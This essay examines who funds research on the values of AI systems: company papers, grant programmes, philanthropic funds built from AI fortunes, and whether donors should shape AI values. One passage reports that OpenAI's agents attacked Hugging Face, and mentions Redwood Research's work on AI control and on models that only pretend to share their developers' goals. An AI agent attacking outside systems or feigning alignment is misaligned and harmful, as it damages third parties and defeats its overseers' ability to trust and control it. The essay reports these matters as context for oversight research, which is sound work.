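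Saffron Huang co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project and worked on Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's experiment with public input. She later joined Anthropic and led a study of the values Claude expresses in real conversations.

### What companies publish

Published papers offer a broader view than individual programmes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025, by authors at five companies and six American universities. The team, at the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit, searched for words such as "safety" and "ethics" and used an AI model to check the results, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They then used a model to sort these papers into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. For most comparisons,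 they divided credit for joint papers among institutions in proportion to the number of authors at each.

The study found that companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers dealt with a set of high-risk subjects including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Companies produced about six papers on behavioural risks such as flattery, and neither companies nor universities produced any on addiction to AI or relationships with it.

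The counts also allow a rough test of whether companies study the faults their customers notice. About 1.6 per cent of company papers and 0.8 per cent of university papers were on accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors. About 0.5 per cent of company papers and 1.5 per cent of university papers were on misinformation, which includes spam and phishing and usually harms someone other than the user. One would expect this pattern if customers determined what companies study, but it rests on about 24 company papers on accuracy and eight on misinformation, which the researchers found by keyword search.

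None of the eight categories corresponds to values research. The alignment category includes both making a model useful to its customers (direct alignment) and making it respect human values (social alignment), and the counts don't separate the two. Each paper could have only one category, and several well-known papers on flattery were counted under alignment. The sample also lacks a highly cited OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Strauss and colleagues added papers from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic but not from Meta's, and they included no Chinese developers. Their data ends before OpenAI's survey and Anthropic's new constitution.

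Counting papers also misses work that companies don't publish, and it is a poor measure of spending or influence. A paper may take a week or cost millions of dollars. Claude's constitution probably matters more to AI values than a hundred ordinary papers, but it would count as one paper at most.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read and scored 94 papers on "value alignment" by hand for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that most never define values and instead rely heavily on preferences, such as which of two answers a person likes better. Much of this literature is therefore about making a model follow preferences that somebody else has supplied, although its name suggests work on specifying values. The sample may exaggerate this, because the team started from four influential technical papers, written largely at AI companies, and kept only papers that cited them.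 Philosophers who write about values without citing those papers would not appear. Several members of the team work at Google, so at least one company employs people who criticise the field in public.

### Larger sums for neighbouring subjects

Companies have spent more on subjects close to AI values. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI worked through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to create the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropists. The fund started with more than $10 million for independent research and has concentrated on testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Almost everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't help with those, so the research mostly concerns whether a model could help rather than which values it should have.

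The arrangement resembles the four firms' deal in the worked example. The fund now appears to be winding down, possibly because of free riding, though a fund of fixed size also closes when it has spent its money.

Anthropic's $200 million Economic Futures Research Fund is 200 times the value of OpenAI's ten democratic grants. It pays for research on AI's economic effects, which reach many people who never use AI, including workers whose jobs it changes. Some findings could inform decisions about values, for example by establishing who loses when a company automates a task, but they won't settle how much an AI should care about those losses.

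Anthropic's $200 million fund for research on economic effects is strong evidence that AI companies can afford public research and will sometimes pay for findings that competitors can use. Governments and voters already worry about jobs, so this research may do more for a company's standing than a study of letters to landlords. The $200 million has been committed but not necessarily spent, and it excludes what founders and employees have pledged to charity from their own AI wealth.

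### Publicity, product development or public service

Critics have described companies' work on values as public relations or product development. The VentureBeat writer who interviewed the Collective Alignment team giggled on first hearing of it and wondered whether it was a stunt, but ended up supporting the attempt. Smart and colleagues quote a critic named Dai, who says alignment work often becomes "product development in disguise" because of the money at stake. They also report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company described its method as aligned with human values, although no outsider had evaluated that claim.

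OpenAI's own explanation is that no single person, company or country should decide how AI behaves. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how people shape its behaviour. Its staff have been more modest. Tyna Eloundou, one of the two original members of the team, conceded that many would call democratic rules for AI a "moonshot", while her colleague Teddy Lee hoped that outsiders would help the company see its blind spots. Lee's reason is compatible with the critics' second explanation, because finding blind spots also improves the company's product.

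Public relations could explain why the budget for the grants was small and why the company was free to ignore the results. It explains less well why Anthropic uses Claude's constitution in training, or why OpenAI described popular proposals it had turned down. Product development explains why OpenAI asked people to rank chatbot answers, but not why it then gave the data away, unless it expected to gain more from goodwill and outside research than it lost to competitors.

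Outsiders can't tell from this record why a company paid for research, because a sincere company and one that wanted good publicity could have run the same survey. What the money bought matters more to the neighbour than the motive. The grant teams' code and the CoVal data, which OpenAI paid for, are public goods, and a university could already use them to study complaints to landlords.

A company's motives affect which questions it will pay for next. Companies that want publicity or better products have reason to favour subjects people already argue about, such as politics, sex and medical advice. OpenAI has consulted the public most on these subjects. None of the eight questions it suggested to its grant teams mentioned people not yet born.

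## What philanthropy funds and how it chooses

A foundation with an endowment doesn't have to please shareholders or voters, so it can wait decades for results and fund research on questions that most people find strange, such as whether an AI system could suffer. It could pay a philosopher to work out what AI systems owe to people born in 2100, even if nobody would ever buy the result. Companies and ministers would find it hard to justify that spending to shareholders or to voters who want shorter hospital queues. A common objection to letting donors influence AI values is that they don't have to answer to either group.

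Some funders justify their grants with the economics of public goods. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is putting more than $125 million into open scientific datasets for medicine. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explain that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive to fund them. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, makes a similar case for work on guardrails. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), he thinks governments will move too slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves, so philanthropy should pay for public goods until regulators are ready. Neither argument was about values research, but both apply to the tenant's neighbour, who isn't a customer and whom regulators are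 unlikely to consider soon.

### What would happen without the grant

A grant does good only to the extent that it makes the world better than it would have been otherwise. This difference, called the grant's counterfactual impact, can be much smaller than the value of the research it funds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a study of unfair letters to landlords costs $200,000 and would bring society $2 million of benefit. There is a 25 per cent chance that another foundation would pay for it anyway. In that case the grant frees the other foundation to fund its next-best project, which is worth $800,000. The donor's expected impact is

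0.75 × $2 million + 0.25 × $800,000 = $1.7 million.

A study of how to make assistants more reliable for paying customers costs the same and would bring $4 million of benefit, but there is a 90 per cent chance that an AI company would do it without the grant. The donor's expected impact is only $400,000, plus whatever good the company does with the money it saves, so the less valuable study is probably the better grant.

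The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, tries to apply this reasoning. Its *Research Grants 2025* says that the foundation avoids funding work likely to happen soon without its support. For example, it is unlikely to fund research aimed at patents or commercially valuable results, because other money is usually available. The foundation acknowledges that it is often hard to judge whether work would happen anyway.

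If a company would do the same study two years later, a grant only brings the benefits forward by two years. But that is a long time in AI, and if MacAskill and Davidson are right that early choices about AI character persist, a rule adopted two years late may never have the same influence.

A donor also has to consider what the next dollar would do, which may be much less than earlier dollars did. In the earlier example, the philanthropist's $9 million produces an average of $6.67 of benefit per dollar, but one more dollar would add only $3.33. Donors who judge a field by its past successes tend to overestimate what their own gift can do.

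A funder can't observe what would have happened without its grants, but it can get some idea by checking, a year or two later, what became of the projects it narrowly rejected. If most of them went ahead with other money, many of its successful applicants could probably have done the same. The benefit of values research is harder to estimate, because it depends on whether any company changes its assistant in response. Donors could ask companies beforehand what evidence would change their minds, but donors would then drift towards questions that companies already care about.

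### Funders close to values research

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, supports some of the least commercial work. Its *Request for Proposals*, which closed in July 2026, covered whether AI systems could be conscious, what moral and legal standing they might have, and how society should react. The announcement describes valence and preferences as especially neglected, since researchers ask whether an AI is conscious far more often than what it would mean for an AI to experience something as good or bad. This is research on values because it concerns whose interests count, and if some AI systems have interests, a rule for the tenant's letter might have to account for the assistant's as well as the neighbour's.

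Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also supports work on AI welfare, as well as work on cooperation between advanced AI systems and on preventing misuse. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders published by a grant-making platform, lists Macroscopic's grants as ranging from $100,000 to $15 million. Macroscopic finds most of its projects through its own research and doesn't answer most proposals, so a philosopher with a good idea but no contacts may have little chance of getting funded.

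The Cooperative AI Foundation generally rejects work on aligning one AI with one person. It thinks the most important failures of cooperation occur when agents have different objectives. It is particularly interested in work that could benefit society on a very large scale, such as AI tools that help whole populations make decisions together. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, it leaves a large part of direct alignment to others and funds some of the work that social alignment needs. However, much of the research it funds concerns how agents with different aims can cooperate, not which aims they should have. Its grants have ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000.

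Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, pays for humanities scholars and AI researchers to work together. Its *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP* (2025) offered $100,000 to $800,000 per project, with 15 to 25 awards expected. The programme aims to use AI to help answer questions in the humanities, and to use the humanities to improve AI, which handles historical and cultural differences badly. A project that helps a model read old manuscripts would qualify, though it would not help specify what values the model should have. A project on how different cultures understand duties to neighbours might also qualify, and would be much more useful for that purpose.

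Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American philanthropies including the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations, describes itself as a five-year, $500 million initiative to make AI serve the public good (Humanity AI, 2026). In September 2026 it opened a $10 million call for projects led by the communities that AI affects, with grants of $75,000 to $1 million. One of its examples is a coalition of teachers that convenes an assembly to set guidelines for AI in schools. Such an assembly would consult the public about values, and it could give a say to people who never chose the technology.

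Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) rules out "research-only" projects, meaning those that are mainly research and don't advance community leadership and action. It also limits the call to American communities and to education, work and the arts. These rules would exclude a study of unfair letters to landlords. They would also exclude most philosophy about future people, because future people can't lead a project. The coalition understandably wants research that people will act on, since it otherwise does no good. But basic research, where Arrow expected the worst shortfall, often has no user when it begins.

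Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's digest lists "positive moralities" and safety specifications for AI among his priorities, but restrictions on AI, such as speed limits and off-switches, also feature prominently. The Corrigibility Research Fund, a smaller funder, supports work on whether an AI accepts correction from people, which is partly an engineering problem and partly a question of how obedient an AI should be. In its first round, the fund gave a total of $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants.

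### What three grants bought

The Mellon Foundation gave Emory University in Atlanta $1.3 million in 2023 to bring humanities scholars into debates about AI. Emory News' *Mellon Foundation awards Emory $1.8 million to expand ethical AI research* (2026) reports that the university and its partners used the money for courses, public events and research, and gave more than $150,000 of it to community projects. One project described gaps in training for Atlanta workers who had lost their jobs to automation. Another, with the tenants' group Housing Justice League, built datasets of unlawful evictions, which led to a collaboration with the mayor's Housing Lab.

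Mellon has since given another $1.8 million, partly for a full-time project manager and a media strategy. Someone writing a rule for the tenant's letter could use the eviction data to judge how much harm a careless accusation might do. But the account of the grant is Emory's own. The university describes what the money paid for but doesn't estimate what would have happened without it, and none of the results it lists is a change to a commercial model.

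The second grant was much smaller. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to build human values into AI, received $100,000 as one of the ten teams in OpenAI's programme of democratic experiments. It asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each person about the values behind their answer, and participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. The institute combined these judgements into a "moral graph". It reported in 2024 that 89 per cent of participants felt well represented and that a similar share thought the result was fair, even when others had not voted for their value.

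This is close to the centre of values research, and the method is public. The result is encouraging for cases where an ordinary vote would leave people bitter, but it measures how participants felt about the process. Those participants may not have included people affected by the chatbot's advice.

For comparison, Coefficient gave about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. Coefficient had paid for this expertise before anyone knew that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. TNW reports that when OpenAI needed outsiders to investigate the attack, Redwood's chief scientist spent six days on site with two researchers from the evaluator METR.

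A donor could prepare for disputes about values in the same way, by funding a team that companies could consult when an assistant's treatment of outsiders causes trouble. The team's success would be harder to recognise, because Redwood and METR could establish what the agents had done, while a team advising on letters to landlords might never be able to show that its answer was right.

### Why the largest safety funders look elsewhere

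Manifund's digest describes Project Tailwind, Coefficient's 2026 call for people to start new safety organisations, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient is open about its focus on catastrophic risks from AI and automatically filters out proposals unrelated to them. The filter would presumably reject a proposal about fairness to neighbours but might pass one about AI that helps someone seize a country.

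The OpenAI Foundation's statements show a similar preference. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's programme on AI resilience, which aims to help society withstand the technology's risks. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he lists four areas: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effect on young people. He chose them because they combine "large, near-term risks and immediate impact". He also writes that OpenAI's early team thought benefiting society depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that he and his colleagues now see alignment as only part of what is needed.

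None of the four areas is about which values to choose, though that admission could have led to a programme on the question. Zaremba describes a safe model as truthful, reliable and "aligned with human intent", but doesn't discuss whose intent should prevail when people disagree. Taylor writes in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the money for model safety will support independent tests, industry standards and foundational research to prevent safety problems or detect them early. The work on young people comes closest to values research. Zaremba hopes that evidence about AI's effect on their learning and relationships will shape design principles for all AI products.

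There is a good argument for these priorities. An engineered pandemic that killed a large part of humanity would matter far more than how politely AI assistants treat other people. People who disagree about almost everything else also agree that they don't want such a pandemic, so a donor can be fairly confident that preventing one would be good.

But this doesn't justify giving values research nothing. Suppose spending G million dollars on catastrophic risk research brings 200√G million dollars of benefit, and spending the same amount on values research brings a tenth as much, 20√G million. A donor does the most good by spending until another dollar would achieve the same in either field, which happens when catastrophic risk research has 100 times as much money as values research. With $1 billion to spend and no other funders, the donor would put about $10 million into values research. The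 square roots are invented, but in any model where the first projects in a field do the most good, the donor does the most good by spending something on a neglected field, unless even its best projects are poor.

Zaremba notes that AI companies invest substantially in model safety, which weakens the case for technical grants, since some of the work might happen without them. He answers that society also needs independent institutions. This argument is convincing for audits like Redwood's, because a company that investigates itself will always arouse suspicion, but less so for research that a company's own engineers would do within months.

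Politics may also play a part, though the funders don't give it as a reason. Many of the people who first paid for AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Berger told an interviewer that the name now has "a lot of baggage". Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the Trump White House has sharply criticised the movement, and says that comparing the value of future and present people is among the ideas that attract ridicule. Foundations are free to fund unpopular questions, but doing so is more likely than a grant to stop pandemics to reduce their influence in the rest of their work.

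### Fortunes made from AI

Much larger sums may soon be available. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at roughly $370 billion. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion. One-thousandth of that annual giving would be $37 million, or 37 times what OpenAI spent on its ten democratic grants.

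| Source | Approximate value | How firm is it? | When could money flow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the IPO price | Voluntary and revocable | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic employees' gifts and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | An estimate of shares pledged and the match they would attract | Mostly from spring 2027 |
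| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion at the IPO price | The company has contributed the shares and owns the fund | No timetable yet |
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion in October 2025 | The foundation owns the shares | It is already making grants |

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropic causes. Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's securities filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders haven't decided how much to give, when, or to whom. They can sell some of their shares about six months after November 18, 2026, but must wait up to a year from that date to sell them all.

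Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the same promise at $79.4 billion a month earlier, using the last private share price. Sataua also found that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their shares and still help direct the founders' controlling votes. The founders can therefore keep the promise without giving up control, which removes one reason to break it.

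The chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the pledge in January 2026 as a response to the danger that AI will concentrate wealth enough to "break society". That concern is about who gets the money, and only indirectly about how AI should behave. The founders have a long-standing interest in comparing causes. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* recounts that Amodei and a fellow founder, Jared Kaplan, talked as doctoral students about investigating which charities do the most good. Donors who think like this might be open to the counterfactual case for values research, or might equally conclude that malaria nets are a better use of the money.

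Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a separate Public Benefit Fund, and that the board could add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the IPO price of $83, and about $100 billion by December 4, when Fortune reported that the stock was trading about 45 per cent above that price.

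Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability research inside the company because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. It created a separate fund to pursue its mission in other ways, such as large gifts to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people. This roughly matches the theory of joint products. By the same reasoning, the fund should support research on what assistants owe to non-users, because the company can capture so little of the value of that research. But the example Anthropic discusses is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it has not yet published details of how the fund will make decisions.

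Anthropic's employees may be able to act sooner. About half take part in a programme in which the company adds up to three shares for each one they donate. Most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Many may then use donor-advised funds, which let the giver recommend grants later and which American law doesn't require to pay out a minimum amount each year. Some employees have worked on Claude's values and know which questions remain open, so a few could become unusually well-informed donors to this field.

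*Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation's three main programmes cover disease, AI resilience, and civil society, and it is developing a separate one on jobs. It expects to invest at least $1 billion across its programmes within about a year. In October 2026 it gave $50 million to 163 community organisations, which may use the money to explore how AI could help with their work and how local people could shape how AI is used (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Some of them may consult the public about values, but the grants are unrestricted and don't require it.

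Zaremba wrote in June that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. It had still not published a list of them by November 1, according to Manifund's digest, so some could be for values research. The small resilience team includes Divya Siddarth, who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project and worked on Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, so the foundation has someone who knows the field well whether or not it creates a programme for it.

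According to TNW, this money rises and falls with the share prices of the companies that the recipients study. If AI shares crash, budgets for independent research will shrink, perhaps just as companies cut their own. Some funders try to stay financially independent of AI companies. Coefficient normally donates its stakes in them to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. Researchers who want to criticise Anthropic's constitution could apply to funders like these, but a growing share of the money will come from people who helped to build Claude or ChatGPT, as they start to give away their new fortunes.

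## Whether donors may shape decisions about AI values

A donor who fills a gap in research funding also gains some say over what gets studied. Suppose someone who made a fortune in AI gives $50 million for a study of what AI systems owe to people not yet born, which no company would have paid for. The donor chooses the subject and probably the team, and the conclusions may end up in assistants used by millions of people who had no say in choosing the donor.

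How much a donor's influence matters depends on what the donor funds. Donors can fund research alone, whose results anyone can use or ignore. They can fund persuasion, such as a campaign to get companies to adopt a study's conclusions or officials to require them. They can also fund the process that makes the decision, such as an assembly whose verdict a company has promised to follow. Donors are often tempted to fund all three, because a study does no good if nobody acts on it.

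### Answering to nobody

In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich explained why a large foundation is an odd institution in a democracy. Customers can leave a company and voters can vote out a government, but the public has no comparable way to punish a foundation for bad choices. The people who know a foundation's work best often hope for a grant from it, so they have good reason not to criticize it openly.

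Other taxpayers also help to pay for the study, though they didn't choose it and might think it absurd. If a deduction saves the donor 35 cents for every dollar given, the $50 million study costs the donor $32.5 million and the government $17.5 million. A donor who gives shares that have risen in value can usually avoid tax on the gain as well. This part of the objection wouldn't apply to a donor who claimed no tax relief, but that donor still wouldn't be accountable to anyone.

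Reich would keep foundations. He argues that many foundations with different interests can make society more pluralistic by supporting things the majority would neglect. He also argues that they can pay for slow, risky experiments that companies and governments avoid, and that the public can then adopt whatever works.

Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, provide most of Coefficient's money. Tuna made a similar point when she told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the freedom to take risks is one of philanthropy's "most underused, structural advantages". That freedom comes from the lack of accountability that Reich objects to, so a society that wants the experiments has to put up with some of it.

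The $50 million study fits Reich's defence well as long as the gift pays only for research, since companies and governments have little reason to fund such research themselves. But the defence depends on the public being able to judge the experiment afterwards. If a foundation tries out a new kind of school, a school board or legislature usually decides whether to copy it. An AI company could put the study's conclusions into its model specification without asking anyone outside the company, so the public would have no chance to reject them.

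### Power, paternalism and self-government

Emma Saunders-Hastings, who is less concerned with tax, starts *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) from the idea that citizens of a democracy should relate to one another as equals. Even generous gifts that do a lot of good can undermine this equality. They may give donors power over things that other people should control, and they may be paternalistic, replacing people's own judgement of what is good for them with the donor's.

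If a donor pays a single university $10 million a year for five years, the researchers will soon depend on the next instalment. The donor can then influence their conclusions without dictating them, because the researchers can guess which ones would be unwelcome. Paying the full amount at the start and letting the researchers choose their methods would remove much of this power. The donor's influence over companies is harder to remove, because a company that wants advice about future people will have no alternative if this is the only large study of the subject.

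The charge of paternalism is harder to apply, since people born in 2100 have no judgement yet for the donor to override. But if the study recommends that AI systems promote a particular idea of the good life, assistants that follow it might shape the tastes of people who would otherwise have been free to reject that idea. This objection applies less to a study of how to leave future people a wide choice than to a study of what they ought to want.

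Theodore Lechterman argues in *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022) that people should decide the most important matters of their common life jointly and as equals. On this view, who makes a decision matters, as well as whether it is good. If a benefactor gave a town an excellent charter, its people would still lose something by not having written it themselves.

Whether Lechterman's argument applies to AI depends on whether a model's values are more like a newspaper's editorial line or a law. A newspaper's owner may choose its editorial line, and readers who dislike it can buy another paper. What AI systems owe to future people seems closer to a law, because the people affected can't switch to a competitor. But research on that question doesn't itself set a model's values, so the argument gives little reason to object to a gift that pays only for research.

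Whether donors may pay for persuasion is more doubtful. Everyone may argue for what they believe, but hardly anyone can spend millions of dollars on it. American law heavily taxes private foundations' spending on most kinds of lobbying. Persuading a company to change its product doesn't count as lobbying, so that tax doesn't apply, even if the change would affect more people than most laws do.

Many people object most strongly when a donor pays for the decision-making process itself. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan gave about $350 million to a nonprofit that helped American election offices run the vote during the pandemic. More than 20 states have since banned or restricted private money for running elections. An assembly on AI and future people funded by one donor might be scrupulously fair, but its budget and subject would still depend on that donor's goodwill.

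The democratic argument also has the weakness that no electorate includes everyone a popular assistant affects. American voters could pass a law that binds a company in San Francisco, but the company's users in Kenya and people born in 2100 would have no vote. And a donor can hardly take a decision away from a democratic body if no such body is about to make it.

### An altruist who is mistaken

Even someone with good intentions may give an AI system goals that society does not share. Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfect altruist, who cares about everyone else's welfare as much as their own, setting the system's goals. The system would then be socially aligned. But if the altruist is wrong about what society prefers, or society changes its mind, "the supposed altruist would become a dictator". Korinek and Balwit consider this a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct the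 mistake.

The warning is about people who control AI systems, so it applies to donors only to the extent that companies follow the recommendations of studies the donors fund. If companies are free to reject that research, a donor can be badly mistaken without dictating to anyone.

Mistakes about future people are easy to make because the answer depends heavily on how researchers weigh different people's interests. Korinek and Balwit describe a utilitarian rule, which sums everyone's welfare with equal weight, and a Rawlsian rule, which aims to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. In an invented example, a restriction on AI costs each of 10 billion people alive today $100 and brings each of a trillion future people $2. If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, the restriction is justified under the utilitarian rule, because its $2 trillion benefit exceeds its $1 trillion cost.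 It is not justified under the Rawlsian rule if the worst-off person is alive today. A donor who picks a team of utilitarians therefore comes close to picking the answer without seeing any drafts.

Society has no settled view about which rule is right, so the donor's own view may fill the gap.

Paying engineers instead of philosophers wouldn't avoid the difficulty. In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Dung argues that even the technical side of the field involves value judgements throughout. When researchers report that a training method makes a model more helpful, the claim depends on what counts as helpful. They often leave that judgement to paid raters, who may mark down long, nuanced answers because these take effort to read. Someone who thinks such answers help people more could conclude from the same experiment that the method failed.

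Researchers also have to decide how much evidence they need before declaring a model aligned. Declaring a model aligned when it isn't may do far more harm than the opposite mistake, so any standard they set involves a judgement about harm.

One reply is that researchers could state their results conditionally, for example by saying that a method works if you accept these raters' idea of helpfulness. Dung thinks this would sometimes help but that researchers seldom do it. None of the abstracts of the empirical studies he discusses identifies any assumption as ethical, though he discusses only a few papers and says a comprehensive review would be needed to confirm the pattern. The 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read provide some support for it. Their first scoring sheet didn't ask whether a paper defined values, because they assumed that papers on value alignment would engage with values.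 They added the question once they saw how few did.

Dung complains that researchers manage these judgements badly, since they leave them unstated and have no systematic way of making them. He worries that the profit-seeking companies doing most of the leading work might practise "alignment washing", publishing alignment research to improve their image while avoiding approaches that would hurt their business. They might also distort the whole field, much as tobacco companies did by choosing which scientists to fund. He still wants them to do the research, because otherwise they would probably spend the money making their systems more capable.

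Dung also thinks that a liberal society should leave private citizens some room to try to improve the world, even if the public disagrees with them. He thinks public opinion should inform and modestly constrain alignment research, but not fully control it. This seems a reasonable standard for donors too. But donors probably need tighter limits than researchers, because a donor with unusual views can fund a hundred careers' worth of work on them, while a researcher can contribute only one.

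### Money from the companies under study

Suppose the donor of the $50 million still owns $1 billion of shares in an AI company. If the study led the company to give up a product worth 6 per cent of its value, the donor would lose $60 million, more than the cost of the study. Pledging the shares to charity doesn't remove this conflict of interest. If the donor has pledged 80 per cent of them, as Anthropic's founders have, charities would lose $48 million of that, so even a selfless donor would have a reason to hope for a different conclusion.

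The Next Web observes that the new money all comes from a handful of AI companies, whether it arrives as founders' shares, employees' shares or company budgets. Older funders may not be much more independent. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn also have much of their wealth in AI, but gives no figures.

Personal ties can matter as much as shares. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his move from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, to help design Claude's constitution. He had led the team that investigated the main beliefs behind the funder's choice of causes. That seems excellent preparation for the job, and nothing suggests that anyone behaved improperly. But if a philosopher asks Coefficient to fund a critique of the constitution, the people deciding may be Carlsmith's former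 colleagues.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to list relationships that could bias them, including those with close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team may then recommend telling the people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the staff member from the investigation. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list. These rules are sensible, but the lists of relationships stay inside the organisation, so an applicant who wants to criticise someone can't check whether the reviewer is that person's friend.

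Coefficient went further in October 2026. It sometimes invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and could make money if they succeed. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient will by default immediately donate any shares it receives to the charity, so neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, will keep a financial interest in the companies. Manifund reports that these investments may total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The charity will benefit if the shares rise in value, but it doesn't make AI policy.

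This removes one conflict, but it doesn't cover the personal investments of Coefficient's donors or its dependence on future ones. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and names it as one of the two main organisations likely to handle the new fortunes. Even if a funder owns no AI shares, it may hesitate to offend potential donors with large holdings.

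The Astralis Foundation avoids that problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. Manifund reports that Astralis still planned to reach about $100 million in 2026, so a funder can turn down AI money and still grow large. But Astralis concentrates on AI safety and governance in Asia and Europe and doesn't accept unsolicited requests, so a philosopher with a proposal about future people couldn't simply apply.

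In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited nine outside organisations to comment on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose overall effects were in dispute. They could approve, object or abstain, and the fund has named only four of them. Their comments may catch some mistakes, but they give the public little control, because the fund chose the organisations and can ignore their objections.

### How people received Anthropic's fund

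In ABC News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (2026), Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund but warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology magnates, who had assumed that being good at business would make them good at philanthropy. He advised the fund to support existing nonprofits with strong records, and said he wouldn't get too excited until he saw what it did.

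Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of "playing games". He said the company was trying to win public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure.

Marcus's criticism about control is hard to dismiss, since the fund is part of Anthropic and the company has not yet explained how the fund will be governed. Buchanan's advice would help with competence but do less about control, because Anthropic would still choose the nonprofits. The advice also suits work on malaria or homelessness better than values research, where few organisations have a long record.

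Anthropic has said the fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. This rules out the most obvious way of using it to influence officials, although the company can still lobby from its own budget. The fund could pay for research on what AI companies owe to the public. Unless someone outside Anthropic chose the researchers, readers would have good reason to question any finding that favoured the company.

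### If donors stayed out

Companies will release models whether or not anyone has studied how those models should treat the interests of future people. Their staff will decide this, perhaps without noticing, so refusing donors' money wouldn't give such decisions to the public. This strengthens the argument by Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, for paying for guardrails until regulators are ready.

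A good argument against keeping donors out altogether is that company executives don't answer to voters either, and they have more direct control over AI systems than any donor. The worry that a mistaken altruist could become a dictator also applies to a mistaken product manager. An independent study at least gives critics something to compare the company's choices with.

But the argument supports donations only when they add another voice. A study paid for by Anthropic's founders adds less independence than the same study paid for by someone with no stake in the company. The slowness of governments justifies, at most, preparing options that a public body can later accept or reject. It does not entitle a donor to decide in a government's place.

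Berger's reply to a different criticism is less convincing. The Next Web reports that he was asked whether this kind of giving ignores the American democratic institutions that made the fortunes possible. He said Coefficient does fund work in the United States, but doesn't fund more because causes there already get comparatively more support. His answer explains where the money goes, but doesn't address the part of the objection about who decides.

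### What would make the gift more acceptable

| Remedy | How it might change the $50 million study | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Many funders | Ten donors with different views give $5 million each | All ten are rich, and they may know one another |
| Open data | The team publishes its surveys, reasoning and abandoned drafts | Critics need money of their own to make use of them |
| Disclosure | The donor publishes the grant agreement and any AI shareholdings | Readers learn of a bias but can't remove it |
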